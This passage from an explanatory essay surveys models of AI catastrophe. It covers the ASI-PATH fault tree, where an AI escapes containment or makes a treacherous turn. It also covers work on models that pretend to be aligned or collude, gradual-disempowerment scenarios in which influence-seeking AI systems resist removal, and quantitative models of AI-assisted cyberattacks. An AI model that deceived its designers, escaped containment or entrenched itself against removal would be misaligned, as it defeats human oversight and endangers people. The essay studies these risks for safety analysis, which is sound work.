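| Containment fails | People limit the takeoff or restrict the AI's access to the world | Review boards, enhanced human abilities, confinement, policing by other AIs |
| Human attempts to make its goals safe fail | Designers build in safe goals or teach them | Support for safety research |
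| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | Very intelligent minds become cooperative by themselves | None |
| Nobody deters the AI | Somebody convinces it that a catastrophe would be against its interests | None |

Barrett and Baum treat each condition as true or false rather than assigning it a probability, because they thought rigorous estimates would take far more research. Even without probabilities, their model gives a list of places to intervene, which critics of Bostrom's scenario often ask for. The interventions are only examples, so an empty cell doesn't mean that nothing could help.

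An intervention can affect each branch differently, so Barrett and Baum draw a separate arrow to each one. For instance, a review board might fairly easily stop a large project that copies parts of the human brain, but might never notice an AI that emerged from existing computer networks. Brain implants that enhance human abilities could help people keep up with a slow takeoff but not a fast one, and the enhanced people might build a dangerous AI themselves.

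### Below the top layers

The tree breaks several of the six conditions down further. It gives seven routes to a seed AI, including a general human-level AI, an AI that is good only at AI research, and a complete simulation of a human brain. The brain simulation has an AND gate because it requires scanning the brain, turning the scan into a digital model and then running the model.

For containment, Barrett and Baum distinguish between fast and slow takeoffs, each driven by more hardware, faster hardware or better software. After takeoff, containment can fail because nobody tried it or because the AI escaped. They write that containment as a whole fails if the limits on takeoff fail *or* if the containment of the resulting superintelligence fails, but in the next sentence they write that an AI gains its decisive advantage if it takes off *and* nobody contains it. The second version must be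 right, since a superintelligence that stays contained doesn't gain a decisive advantage. If each safeguard failed half the time, independently, the chance of failure would be 25% with "and" and 75% with "or".

When the first three conditions are joined by "and", they have 7 × 6 × 2, or 84, minimal cut sets. One of them is Bostrom's best-known story, in which a general AI quickly improves its own software and then escapes its test environment. Having many cut sets is an advantage over a single story, because a critic who rules out brain simulation, for example, removes only 12 of the 84.

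The least certain part of the tree concerns human attempts to give the AI safe goals. Barrett and Baum consider three approaches: mathematical proof before launch, training during takeoff, and anything else. Each can fail in five ways: people may not try it, the theory may be wrong, the code may contain errors, an adversary may interfere, or something else may go wrong. Each failure can occur before or during takeoff, so the diagram ends in 30 basic events.

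Barrett and Baum also draw a second version of the tree, organised by specific safety measures. Designers could build four kinds of measure into a seed AI: goals that will be safe after takeoff, goals that stay stable, openness to further training, and other measures. Perhaps any one would be enough, in which case this protection is lost only if all four fail. Or perhaps the AI needs all four, since safe goals are useless if they later change. Barrett and Baum don't know which is right, so they label the gate "AND/OR?".

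This uncertainty can matter more than disagreement about the individual figures. Suppose each of the four measures independently has a 30% chance of failing. If one working measure is enough, the overall chance of failure is 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If all four have to work, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. An analyst could assign a probability to each version, as Barrett and Baum suggest, but averaging the two results would hide how important it is to find out which version is correct.

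### Bostrom and Goertzel

A year later, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) put numbers into the tree in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*. They used a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel about three of the six conditions.

On containment, Bostrom expects a treacherous turn, while Goertzel thinks an AI of middling intelligence would give itself away because a web of lies quickly becomes too complicated to keep up. Baum and colleagues call this alternative the "sordid stumble". On human attempts to make goals safe, Bostrom thinks human values are very hard to give to a machine, while Goertzel thinks they are harder to learn than most concepts but not extraordinarily hard. Bostrom also expects an AI with a bad goal to protect that goal from change. Goertzel suggests instead that nearly all superintelligent minds might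 converge on the same values, though he admits people today could find some versions of these abhorrent.

Baum and colleagues translated each position into a probability and then decided how much weight to give Bostrom, with the rest going to Goertzel.

| Condition | Bostrom's position | Goertzel's position | Weight on Bostrom | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% | 51% |
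| Human attempts at safe goals fail | 90% | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| The AI doesn't make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% | 90.5% |
| All three | 51% | 10% | | 25% |

Equal weights give almost the same total, 26%. Baum and colleagues came up with these figures themselves, not Bostrom or Goertzel. They write that they put little effort into them and meant them mainly as an illustration, and they think individual estimates could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Bostrom and Goertzel could also both be mistaken.

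The 25% chance of catastrophe assumes that somebody creates a seed AI that can become superintelligent and that nobody can deter the result, because Baum and colleagues set the other three conditions to 100% for convenience. They doubt that anybody is certain to create such an AI. If the chance of somebody creating one were 20%, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 5%.

The table is more useful for seeing which disagreement matters. Moving from Goertzel's position to Bostrom's multiplies the total by 1.2 for containment, 1.9 for the AI's own goals and 2.25 for human attempts to make the goals safe. The treacherous turn has the smallest effect, despite its importance in Bostrom's scenario. Baum and colleagues allowed it only ten percentage points because containment also depends on other things, such as the speed of takeoff.

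Barrett and Baum also found a link between two conditions that the tree shows as separate. Strict confinement makes an AI less likely to escape, but it may also give the AI less contact with people from whom it could learn human values. Suppose, with invented figures, that containment fails 60% of the time and attempts at safe goals fail 40% of the time, so that both fail 24% of the time. If strict confinement cut containment failures to 30% but raised failures at safe goals to 90%, both would fail 27% of the time. Bostrom has proposed isolating the scientists on a single international project, whereas Goertzel prefers an open one. Their preferences make sense if Bostrom worries more about escape and Goertzel more about the AI failing to learn human values.

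### Common-cause failure

A shared weakness can defeat several safeguards at once, as with the monitor and the emergency shutdown that ran on the same network. Engineers try to show known shared weaknesses in the tree, and use the term "common-cause failure" mainly for those the tree doesn't show, such as a flaw in a batch of identical pumps. NASA gives the example of check valves installed backwards, a mistake that went unnoticed because nobody tested the valves afterwards.

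Suppose a laboratory has three safeguards against a dangerous AI, and each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of cases. Now suppose a shared weakness defeats all three in 2% of cases. Each safeguard still fails 10% of the time overall, so testing them separately would show no difference, but the chance of all three failing is now about 2%. The table shows what happens as the laboratory adds safeguards with the same weakness.

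| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, with the shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.004% |

The second safeguard helps a lot, but the third and fourth add very little. To get well below 2%, the laboratory has to remove the shared weakness or add a safeguard that doesn't have it.

NASA's handbook describes the same problem in a container for bringing samples back to Earth. The designers want at most a 1 in 10 million chance of a leak. Each rubber seal has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so if the seals fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 1 in a billion. But if 10% of seal failures come from a cause that affects all three, the chance of a leak is about 1 in 10,000, which is 1,000 times the designers' limit.

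An engineer can estimate the 10% figure from the history of similar seals. Nobody has such a history for safeguards against a superintelligence, so researchers have to look for shared weaknesses by reasoning about how the safeguards work.

### Overlap among alignment methods

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) did this for seven methods of making an AI's goals or behaviour safe. AI companies increasingly describe their approach as defence in depth, which means relying on several imperfect protections instead of a single perfect one.

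| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate an AI's answers, and training rewards the kind they prefer |
| AI feedback | Another AI rates the answers according to written principles |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable AI |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter activity inside the model that corresponds to concepts such as honesty |
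| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results |
| Scientist AI | Developers build an AI that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own |

Dung and Mai compared these methods against seven conditions under which they might fail. In one, developers reject a method because of its "safety tax", meaning the money or performance they would lose by using it. In another, AI becomes too capable or improves too suddenly. An AI may also learn early in training to pretend that it shares its makers' goals, or several AIs may collude. Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model behave badly in many other areas. Judging an answer may be hardly easier than producing it. Finally, an AI that behaves well in training may generalise from it in dangerous ways.

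Dung and Mai conclude that human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share almost all their weaknesses. All three work within the standard way of building language models, and all need somebody who can judge the AI's output. They are also the easiest for a company to adopt. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but companies may find them too expensive. Every method except Scientist AI is vulnerable to dangerous generalisation.

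Debate and representation engineering complement each other better. Debate could expose an AI that is hiding its aims, whereas representation engineering might miss one that learned to hide them early. Representation engineering, unlike debate, doesn't depend on AIs refusing to collude. Dung and Mai think that combining them could cover nearly all the conditions, but nobody knows whether debate works in practice or whether the two are compatible.

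The analysis doesn't measure how often any two methods fail together. The number of weaknesses they share doesn't show this either, because some weaknesses matter far more often than others. Dung and Mai used published work to reason about which conditions could defeat each method, and they describe the result as exploratory. They also left out monitoring, safety testing and government controls, which may have different weaknesses.

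Even so, their advice to look for methods that fail differently is sound. Suppose a company's present method fails 10% of the time. It could add a similar method that also fails 10% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the first one fails. Both would then fail in 6% of cases. Adding an unrelated method would be safer even if it failed 30% of the time, because both would then fail in only 3% of cases.

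Hidden aims are a good candidate for a common cause within ASI-PATH. An AI that pretends to have safe goals could affect conditions in both halves of the tree by convincing its designers that they have succeeded and persuading them to release it. In 2017, Baum and colleagues gave the treacherous turn little weight, partly because the AI of that time was far from able to outwit people by lying. Dung and Mai cite tentative evidence from 2024 that capable models may pretend to be aligned, which weakens this reason. If Bostrom were right about containment, the 25% in the 2017 calculation would rise only to 30%, but it would rise to 49% if the same deception also made attempts at safe goals fail 90% of the time.

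### What the tree leaves out

Barrett and Baum's fault tree, ASI-PATH, covers only catastrophes in which an AI improves itself until it can dominate the world. It includes "other" branches for unforeseen kinds of seed AI and unforeseen failures of goal safety, but these still require all six main conditions. The tree mostly excludes Carlsmith's scenario of many power-seeking systems, none of which has to improve itself or get ahead of the others. It also mostly excludes catastrophes caused by people who use an obedient AI as a weapon. Barrett and Baum are open about choosing this narrow scope, but because of it, even perfect estimates for every condition wouldn't give the total risk from AI.

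The later *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) has a wider scope than ASI-PATH, mapping the main disagreements in the debate and how they depend on one another. It continues ASI-PATH's purpose but builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The map includes slower progress, intelligence spread across many systems, and the effect of different kinds of safety research. Its software can take probability estimates, so users can see how a change in one belief should affect others. This makes it better suited than ASI-PATH to finding out why two experts disagree, but it doesn't show engineers which combination of failures would cause a disaster.

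Feedback is hard to represent in both kinds of diagram. If system A can fail because of system B, and B because of A, a tree that included both links would be circular. NASA's handbook tells analysts to cut the loop and count only failures that begin inside each system. This works for a spacecraft and its engine, whose signals depend on each other, but less well for two AI companies that each skip tests because the other does. Neither company has an internal fault, and the danger comes from the loop.

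An ordinary fault tree also does little to represent time. Engineers have special gates for failures that must happen in a certain order, but ASI-PATH doesn't use them, even though timing affects several of its branches. Barrett and Baum mention that an early seed AI might improve slowly on poorer hardware and so be easier to contain. But its designers would also have had less time to learn how to make its goals safe. An early date could therefore lower the chance that containment fails and raise the chance that the AI's goals are unsafe, but the tree has no input for the date.

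The hardest failures to include are those that nobody has thought of. An "other" branch reminds readers that they exist, but gives an analyst no evidence for estimating how likely they are. For spacecraft, NASA's analysts usually include the possibility that an astronaut omits a necessary step, but not that the astronaut does something unexpected and harmful, because the list of such actions would be endless. A superintelligence looking for gaps in its containment would make this problem much worse, since it could choose an action that its designers had left off the list.

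Analysts also leave out good luck. Under the handbook's "no miracles" rule, they may not assume, for example, that the thruster's battery dies just when the thruster should have stopped. The rule is sensible in a safety calculation, but luck sometimes does end real disasters. An analyst who applied the rule to the submarine B-59 could not have counted on Arkhipov being aboard.

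## Scenarios of gradual erosion from Kasirzadeh and Kulveit

Barrett and Baum's fault tree cannot represent feedback or the passage of time well. Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University and a group led by Jan Kulveit have each described a catastrophe that depends on both, in which many AI systems do limited damage over years and no superintelligence takes control. Kasirzadeh describes a weakened civilisation that collapses after a final shock. In the scenario from Kulveit's group, people slowly lose their influence over the economy, culture and government, and there need not be any shock or collapse.

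### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual hypothesis "decisive", meaning that a superintelligence causes an abrupt, large-scale event that ends humanity or its prospects. In her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

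An accumulative catastrophe can still end suddenly. If a rusted bridge falls under an ordinary lorry, an engineer will blame the rust, because a sound bridge would have carried the same load. Kasirzadeh similarly claims that when a catastrophe befalls civilisation, the trigger matters less than the years of damage before it.

Kasirzadeh divides the process into four stages from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. The first is a perturbation, such as a software bug in one AI model. Its effects then spread through a network of other systems that rely on the model's output. The third stage is a cascade, in which failures cause further failures, as when the loss of one power station overloads the rest of the grid. AI systems may each build on the faulty output of the one before, or the effects may return to where they started and grow with every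 round. Finally, the whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, like glass that withstands growing pressure until it shatters.

In the accumulative scenario, the danger comes from the combined effects of many sources of disruption, each reaching only some parts of society, rather than from a single superintelligence with access to nearly everything. For example, Kasirzadeh describes a political loop in which citizens resist government surveillance and the government responds with more of it.

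### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Critics say that talk of extinction overshadows these harms. If Kasirzadeh is right, that dispute rests partly on a false choice, because the harms people already study could add up to an existential risk.

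In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. New jobs haven't replaced them, since AI systems maintain and improve themselves. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technology and financial systems. Trading algorithms react to one another so fast that small market movements can turn into crashes.

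In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens, who censor themselves in response. Criminals have taken over household devices and linked them into networks that can attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services and bring down the weakened financial markets, and riots follow. People who have been fed disinformation for years don't trust those trying to restore order. Small errors in the AI systems used for healthcare and communications become serious. Each government is too busy with its own crisis to help anyone else, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars, possibly with AI weapons.

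Kasirzadeh writes that a modest disturbance could be enough to trigger a catastrophe once society is fragile. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is a poor example of this, because it would be a disaster in any society. To find out how much the accumulated damage contributes, we would have to compare the outcome with that of the same attack on a healthy society, where power might return within weeks.

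She also gives little reason to think the collapse would be permanent. She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that today's world is much more closely connected. Her example is Covid-19, which grew from a regional outbreak into a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a disruption can spread, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it's weak evidence that a connected world can't recover from something worse.

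### Losing influence without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending accounts for around 70% of the economy. People visibly influence institutions by voting and boycotting, but the paper argues that the institutions' dependence on people may matter more, though we hardly notice it because we have never lived without it.

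If AI could do nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, the dependence would fade. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that insisted on human officers might fall behind its rivals. This could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Carlsmith's argument, by contrast, involves AI systems that seek power.

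"Gradual Disempowerment" takes its main evidence from rentier states, which get most of their money from oil or similar sources and tend to be less responsive to citizens they don't need to tax. This is a reasonable precedent, but not a strict rule. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, although it was one before it found the oil and also taxes its citizens heavily. In many rich countries, politicians are very careful not to offend pensioners, who no longer work but do vote. This shows that influence can outlast economic usefulness, but not that elections would survive if almost nobody were useful.

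Culture could change in a similar way. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. AI systems that create ideas and pass them on would remove this limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and mostly harmless example of Sydney, a moody and manipulative character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in 2023. Users posted the conversations online, the posts ended up in the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now easily adopt the same character.

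*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes between relative and absolute disempowerment. Suppose, with invented figures, that people now receive all of an economy's income of 100. After automation the economy is worth 2,000, and people receive 10% of it, or 200. They are twice as rich but relatively disempowered, because they direct only a tenth of the spending. Now suppose that automated industries' demand for land and energy has quadrupled the prices of both. The 200 buys only half as much land and energy as the original 100 did. If prices keep rising, people will eventually struggle to meet their basic needs, which would be absolute disempowerment.

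*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) discusses this work alongside three mechanisms proposed by philosopher Adam Bales. AI could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. In the example above, people are disenfranchised while they are getting richer, and incapacitated once they can't afford land, though no AI has set out to dominate anyone.

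Falling wages may not warn people in time to act. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the early tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last ones. Owning the machines could let people live on the profits, but it might not preserve their power. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy owned most of what mattered before the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, many aristocratic families stayed rich for generations, a much better outcome than absolute disempowerment.

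People may also hope that one institution will keep the others in check. For instance, a government could tax AI companies and give everybody an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this would solve the economic problem by making people depend on the state at the point when the state no longer depends on their taxes. They call this shifting the burden. The danger is real, but it isn't an argument against redistribution, since people who can vote are in a stronger position if they also have an income.

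*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models part of the scenario as a pathway in which AI becomes capable, companies adopt it widely, people lose their jobs, and they then can't afford what they need to survive. Separating the steps makes it easier to see what could block the pathway. Redistribution, for example, could keep people who lose their jobs from going hungry, and the paper concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen at these later steps. But because the pathway is linear, it leaves out the effect that worries Kulveit and colleagues most, in which each loss of influence makes the next harder to prevent.

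They think ordinary safety work on individual AI systems would not be enough, because the systems could all behave as intended while society drifted away from what people want. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions AI makes, limiting its role in critical decisions, and taxing its revenues, but they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Most limits on AI would cost money, which gives companies and countries a reason to evade them.

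### Harm with no single culprit

Six years earlier, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a similar loss of influence in *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). He argues that AI will be much better at pursuing goals that are easy to measure than goals that aren't. For example, a police force can use it to reduce reported crime without necessarily reducing crime. At first people notice such problems and choose better measures. As society becomes more complicated, they need AI to do this, and that AI also needs a measurable goal. Eventually the police reduce complaints by hiding their failures, and investors believe they are influencing the world only because their advisers tell them so.

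Christiano calls this going out with a whimper. He also describes going out with a bang, in which training produces some AI systems that seek influence and behave well because that is the best way to get it. During a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, a few automated systems fail, which creates conditions the others weren't trained for, and more of them fail. This resembles Kasirzadeh's cascade, but Christiano better explains why people couldn't recover afterwards. They would have to deal with capable systems that act to keep their influence and that nobody can remove.

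In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) use a decision tree to sort AI harms to a whole society by who is responsible. The first branch depends on whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for the technology. If there is no such group, they call the problem diffusion of responsibility. Their real-world example is the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms from many firms interacted and erased more than $1 trillion of US stock market value in minutes. People intervened and reversed the damage.

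One of their fictional examples shows how a loop could keep going without anyone intending it. Employers use an algorithm to predict whether an applicant will be arrested in the next year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to survive. The police use the same algorithm, so they investigate the unemployed more closely and arrest more of them. The algorithm learns from these arrests, and its predictions become more accurate because people acted on them.

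In a longer story, "The Production Web", Critch and Russell extend this to all of humanity. Companies automate their management and then prefer to trade with other automated companies, which answer faster. Mining, construction, transport and manufacturing firms eventually supply one another without human involvement. Most people are better off for years. By the time people realise that the companies are using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, they depend on those companies for their basic needs. At best, people shut the web down and endure decades of hardship, possibly with famine. At worst, they fight it and lose, or die before they can agree on what to do.

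People could have intervened in these stories, even though no single culprit caused the harm. In the first story, courts try to ban the algorithm and fail, and in the second, auditors can't follow the companies' records. Each failure is a missed opportunity to break the loop. Critch and Russell point to food and drug regulation as a precedent for this kind of intervention. People can't detect a small amount of lead in one meal, but regulators can test for it and keep the total low.

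The table compares these scenarios with those of Kasirzadeh and Kulveit.

| Scenario | Main cause | Final shock | Why people can't recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh's perfect storm | Many AI harms weaken institutions | Yes | Crises in closely connected systems make one another worse |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Institutions stop needing people | Not needed | People have lost the means of exerting pressure |
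| Christiano's whimper | AI pursues what is easy to measure | Not needed | Human reasoning can't compete with AI |
| Christiano's bang | AI systems seek influence | Probably | The AI systems remain in place |
| Critch and Russell's production web | Automated firms trade among themselves | Not needed | People depend on the firms to survive |

### How much difference feedback makes

The probability of these scenarios is hard to estimate. Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's estimate of an additional 50% chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI in a way that leads to extinction. He expects the last people would most likely die between 2040 and 2050. The quoted passage gives no probabilities for the individual steps, so a reader who finds 50% far too high can't tell from it which steps they and Critch disagree about. Kasirzadeh gives no probability and lists measuring accumulative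 risk as an unsolved problem.

A simple calculation can at least show how much depends on feedback. Suppose a first disruption does one unit of damage, and each disruption causes another that is a fraction *g* of its size. The total is

1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g),

provided that *g* is less than one. All the values below are illustrative, since nobody has measured *g* for a society.

| Fraction passed on (*g*) | Total damage |
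|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 1 or more | Grows until nothing is left to damage |

Kasirzadeh's loss of resilience corresponds to a slow rise in *g*. An increase from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only half a unit to the total, which people might not notice. An increase from 0.9 to 0.95 is half as large but adds ten units. A society could therefore cope with similar shocks for decades, become slightly more fragile, and then suffer far more from the next one. Above the threshold of *g* = 1, even a tiny disruption keeps growing.

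This is also why she wants regulators in different sectors to share data about accumulating disruptions, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. But a society at 0.9 may look much like one at 0.8 until a shock arrives.

### Would people resist?

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both scenarios are implausible because society hardly resists in them. He writes that the feedback in them "exclusively" reinforces risks. He also accuses Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt.

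If he is right, the omission matters a lot. Suppose reinforcing feedback alone would give *g* = 0.9, but strikes, lawsuits and new laws offset 0.3 of it. Then *g* falls to 0.6, and the total damage falls from 10 to 2.5. An estimate that left out these responses would be four times too high.

Jedlička gives many examples of resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. Activists have held hunger strikes, and others have tried to sabotage AI models by corrupting their training data. Many of the workers at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. He imagines a possible conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on the industry, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost theirs.

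He also expects that people would lose influence in different ways or at different speeds from country to country. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese government has tighter control over its companies.

Jedlička's most original idea is the "social singularity". A technological singularity is usually a point at which AI advances so fast that it transforms society. He argues that society could be transformed before that point, because people act on what they *expect* AI to do. A bank can fail because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, widespread fear of uncontrollable AI could lead to a ban or an uprising that stops anybody from building it.

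The charge that these feedbacks are all reinforcing is too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the accumulative path is a zigzag, which she explains as possible local recoveries, and she mentions a threshold beyond which negative feedback can no longer contain the process. Her 2040 scenario includes protests, riots and wars, but they only make matters worse, and Jedlička is right that Kasirzadeh never describes a protest that succeeds.

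Kulveit and colleagues address the problem more directly, and their paper already contains much of a reply. They argue that even if people noticed the process and tried to coordinate to stop it, AI would weaken the tools they have used for this in the past. A strike is a threat only if the employer needs the strikers, and a revolution is much harder against automated police that can predict it and won't change sides. Jedlička briefly acknowledges that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-run security forces to prevent a revolution, but he doesn't explain how people would overcome them.

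In 2019, Christiano also expected some resistance, in the form of populist campaigns for reform that would be mostly badly directed. He thought a state that really slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. Such a state might still stay independent for a long time, as North Korea has next to a much richer neighbour, though North Koreans have little influence over their government.

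The machine-breakers fit Kulveit's argument at least as well as Jedlička's, because they resisted and the looms stayed. Jedlička concedes that their direct impact was often short-lived, and that a failed uprising can strengthen the people it was aimed at. The writers in 2023, by contrast, had leverage because the studios still needed their scripts. These cases suggest that resistance is very likely, but its success depends on when it happens.

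If the response that lowers *g* from 0.9 to 0.6 starts only after the fifth disruption, total damage is about 5.1, twice as much as with an immediate response. A response that backfires, as in Kasirzadeh's surveillance loop, could raise *g* to 0.95 and double the damage from 10 to 20. A scenario that includes resistance therefore needs to specify whether the resistance comes while people still have leverage, and whether it makes the next disruption smaller or larger.

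Jedlička doesn't claim certainty, and he accepts that some futures could end in disempowerment and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt. His critique gives good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't establish how much lower the risk of the final outcome is.

### Does the damage have to be permanent?

An existential catastrophe has to be permanent on the usual definitions, and a total damage of 10 or 20 in the calculation doesn't show whether society recovers. The best ending of "The Production Web" involves decades of deprivation but would not count as an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh mentions a weaker version of her hypothesis, about accumulative *catastrophic* risk, and her 2040 scenario supports that version much better.

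Recoverable harm can still increase existential risk. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a severe global shock this century, and a 1% chance that a healthy society would never recover from it. The existential risk from the shock is then 0.20 × 0.01, or 0.2%. If distrust and weak institutions raise the chance of never recovering to 5%, the risk rises fivefold to 1%, even though people could have repaired this damage if the shock had come later.

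Permanence is harder to define for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence "effectively irreversible", which could mean that people cannot regain it or that regaining it would do them too much harm. Critch and Russell compare the second case to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else and must then protect the trees. People who would starve if they switched off the automated economy would be in a similar position. They would still have a choice, and a later generation with its own farms and power stations might choose differently. If a government of machines could stop anyone from building those farms, the loss would be much closer to irreversible.

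## Risk models that put numbers on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Cyberattacks are easier to put numbers on than a gradual loss of influence, because criminals carry out thousands of them every year and the police and security companies publish figures on the damage. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, have used such figures to build risk models, which are scenarios with numerical estimates of likelihood and harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. The researchers want to be able to say, for instance, that if an AI system scores above a certain level on a test, we can be 90% confident that the expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year. They don't claim the method can do this for harms that spread through society over time, such as labour market disruption, so it doesn't cover the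 gradual scenarios.

AI companies mostly test what their systems can do and add safeguards when a system crosses a threshold of ability. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) objects that ability is a source of risk but doesn't measure it. Two systems with the same score could do very different amounts of harm if criminals can get only one of them. And a company that never estimates the harm can't tell whether its safeguards have reduced it enough.

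### From a scenario to a sum of money

In the first of the method's six steps, Murray and colleagues choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of victim and a type of attack. Their lists allow 560 combinations, and they pick a small number that are realistic, have happened often or are ones where AI would help the attacker. This favours familiar attacks. They admit that they may miss attacks that only AI makes possible, but they expect these to be a small part of the risk over the next twelve months.

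Next they split each scenario into four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues further divide the chance of success into the steps of an attack, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that groups attackers' actions under 14 aims. As in Barrett and Baum's fault tree, an attacker may need to complete every step in a set or only one of several alternatives. For simplicity, Murray and colleagues set the usual allowance for unlisted routes to zero, so their estimates exclude any route they didn't foresee.

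The third step is to estimate a baseline, the damage to expect if attackers had no useful AI. The researchers take figures from past cases and published statistics, and ask a specialist to check them. To test this check, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one person.

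The fourth and fifth steps estimate how AI changes each factor, and the sixth combines the estimates. The table uses invented figures to show how the factors combine.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase | Share of the increase (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 | 1.2 times | 17% |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 times | 21% |
| Chance of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 times | 44% |
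| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 times | 17% |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $144 million | 2.9 times | |

The damage nearly triples, even though no single factor doubles, because the increases multiply. The last column divides the overall increase in proportion to the logarithm of each factor's increase. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the shares don't depend on the order in which the factors change. In this example, a defender who wanted to cancel out the effect of AI would do best to reduce the attackers' chance of success.

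### How a test score becomes a probability

Nobody has counted how often criminals succeed with the help of a particular AI system, so the researchers use test scores as indirect evidence. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), does this for nine types of cyberattack. The scores come from two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks for AI. Cybench has 40 puzzles of the kind set in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers rank the tasks in each benchmark by difficulty and choose five, from easy to hard.

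For each of the five tasks, they then ask cybersecurity specialists to imagine an AI for which that task is the hardest it can reliably solve, meaning more than nine times out of ten. The specialists estimate the chance that attackers with full use of this AI would complete a given step of the attack. The five estimates give five points on a curve, from which the researchers can read a probability for any score. If the estimates were 35% for an AI that can solve the third task and 55% for one that can also solve the fourth, an AI halfway between the two would get 45%.

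The questioning follows the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first works alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value is within the range. Asking for the range and the confidence separately is meant to reduce overconfidence. The experts then discuss their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. After the workshop, the experts answer again on their own, and the researchers use only these second answers.

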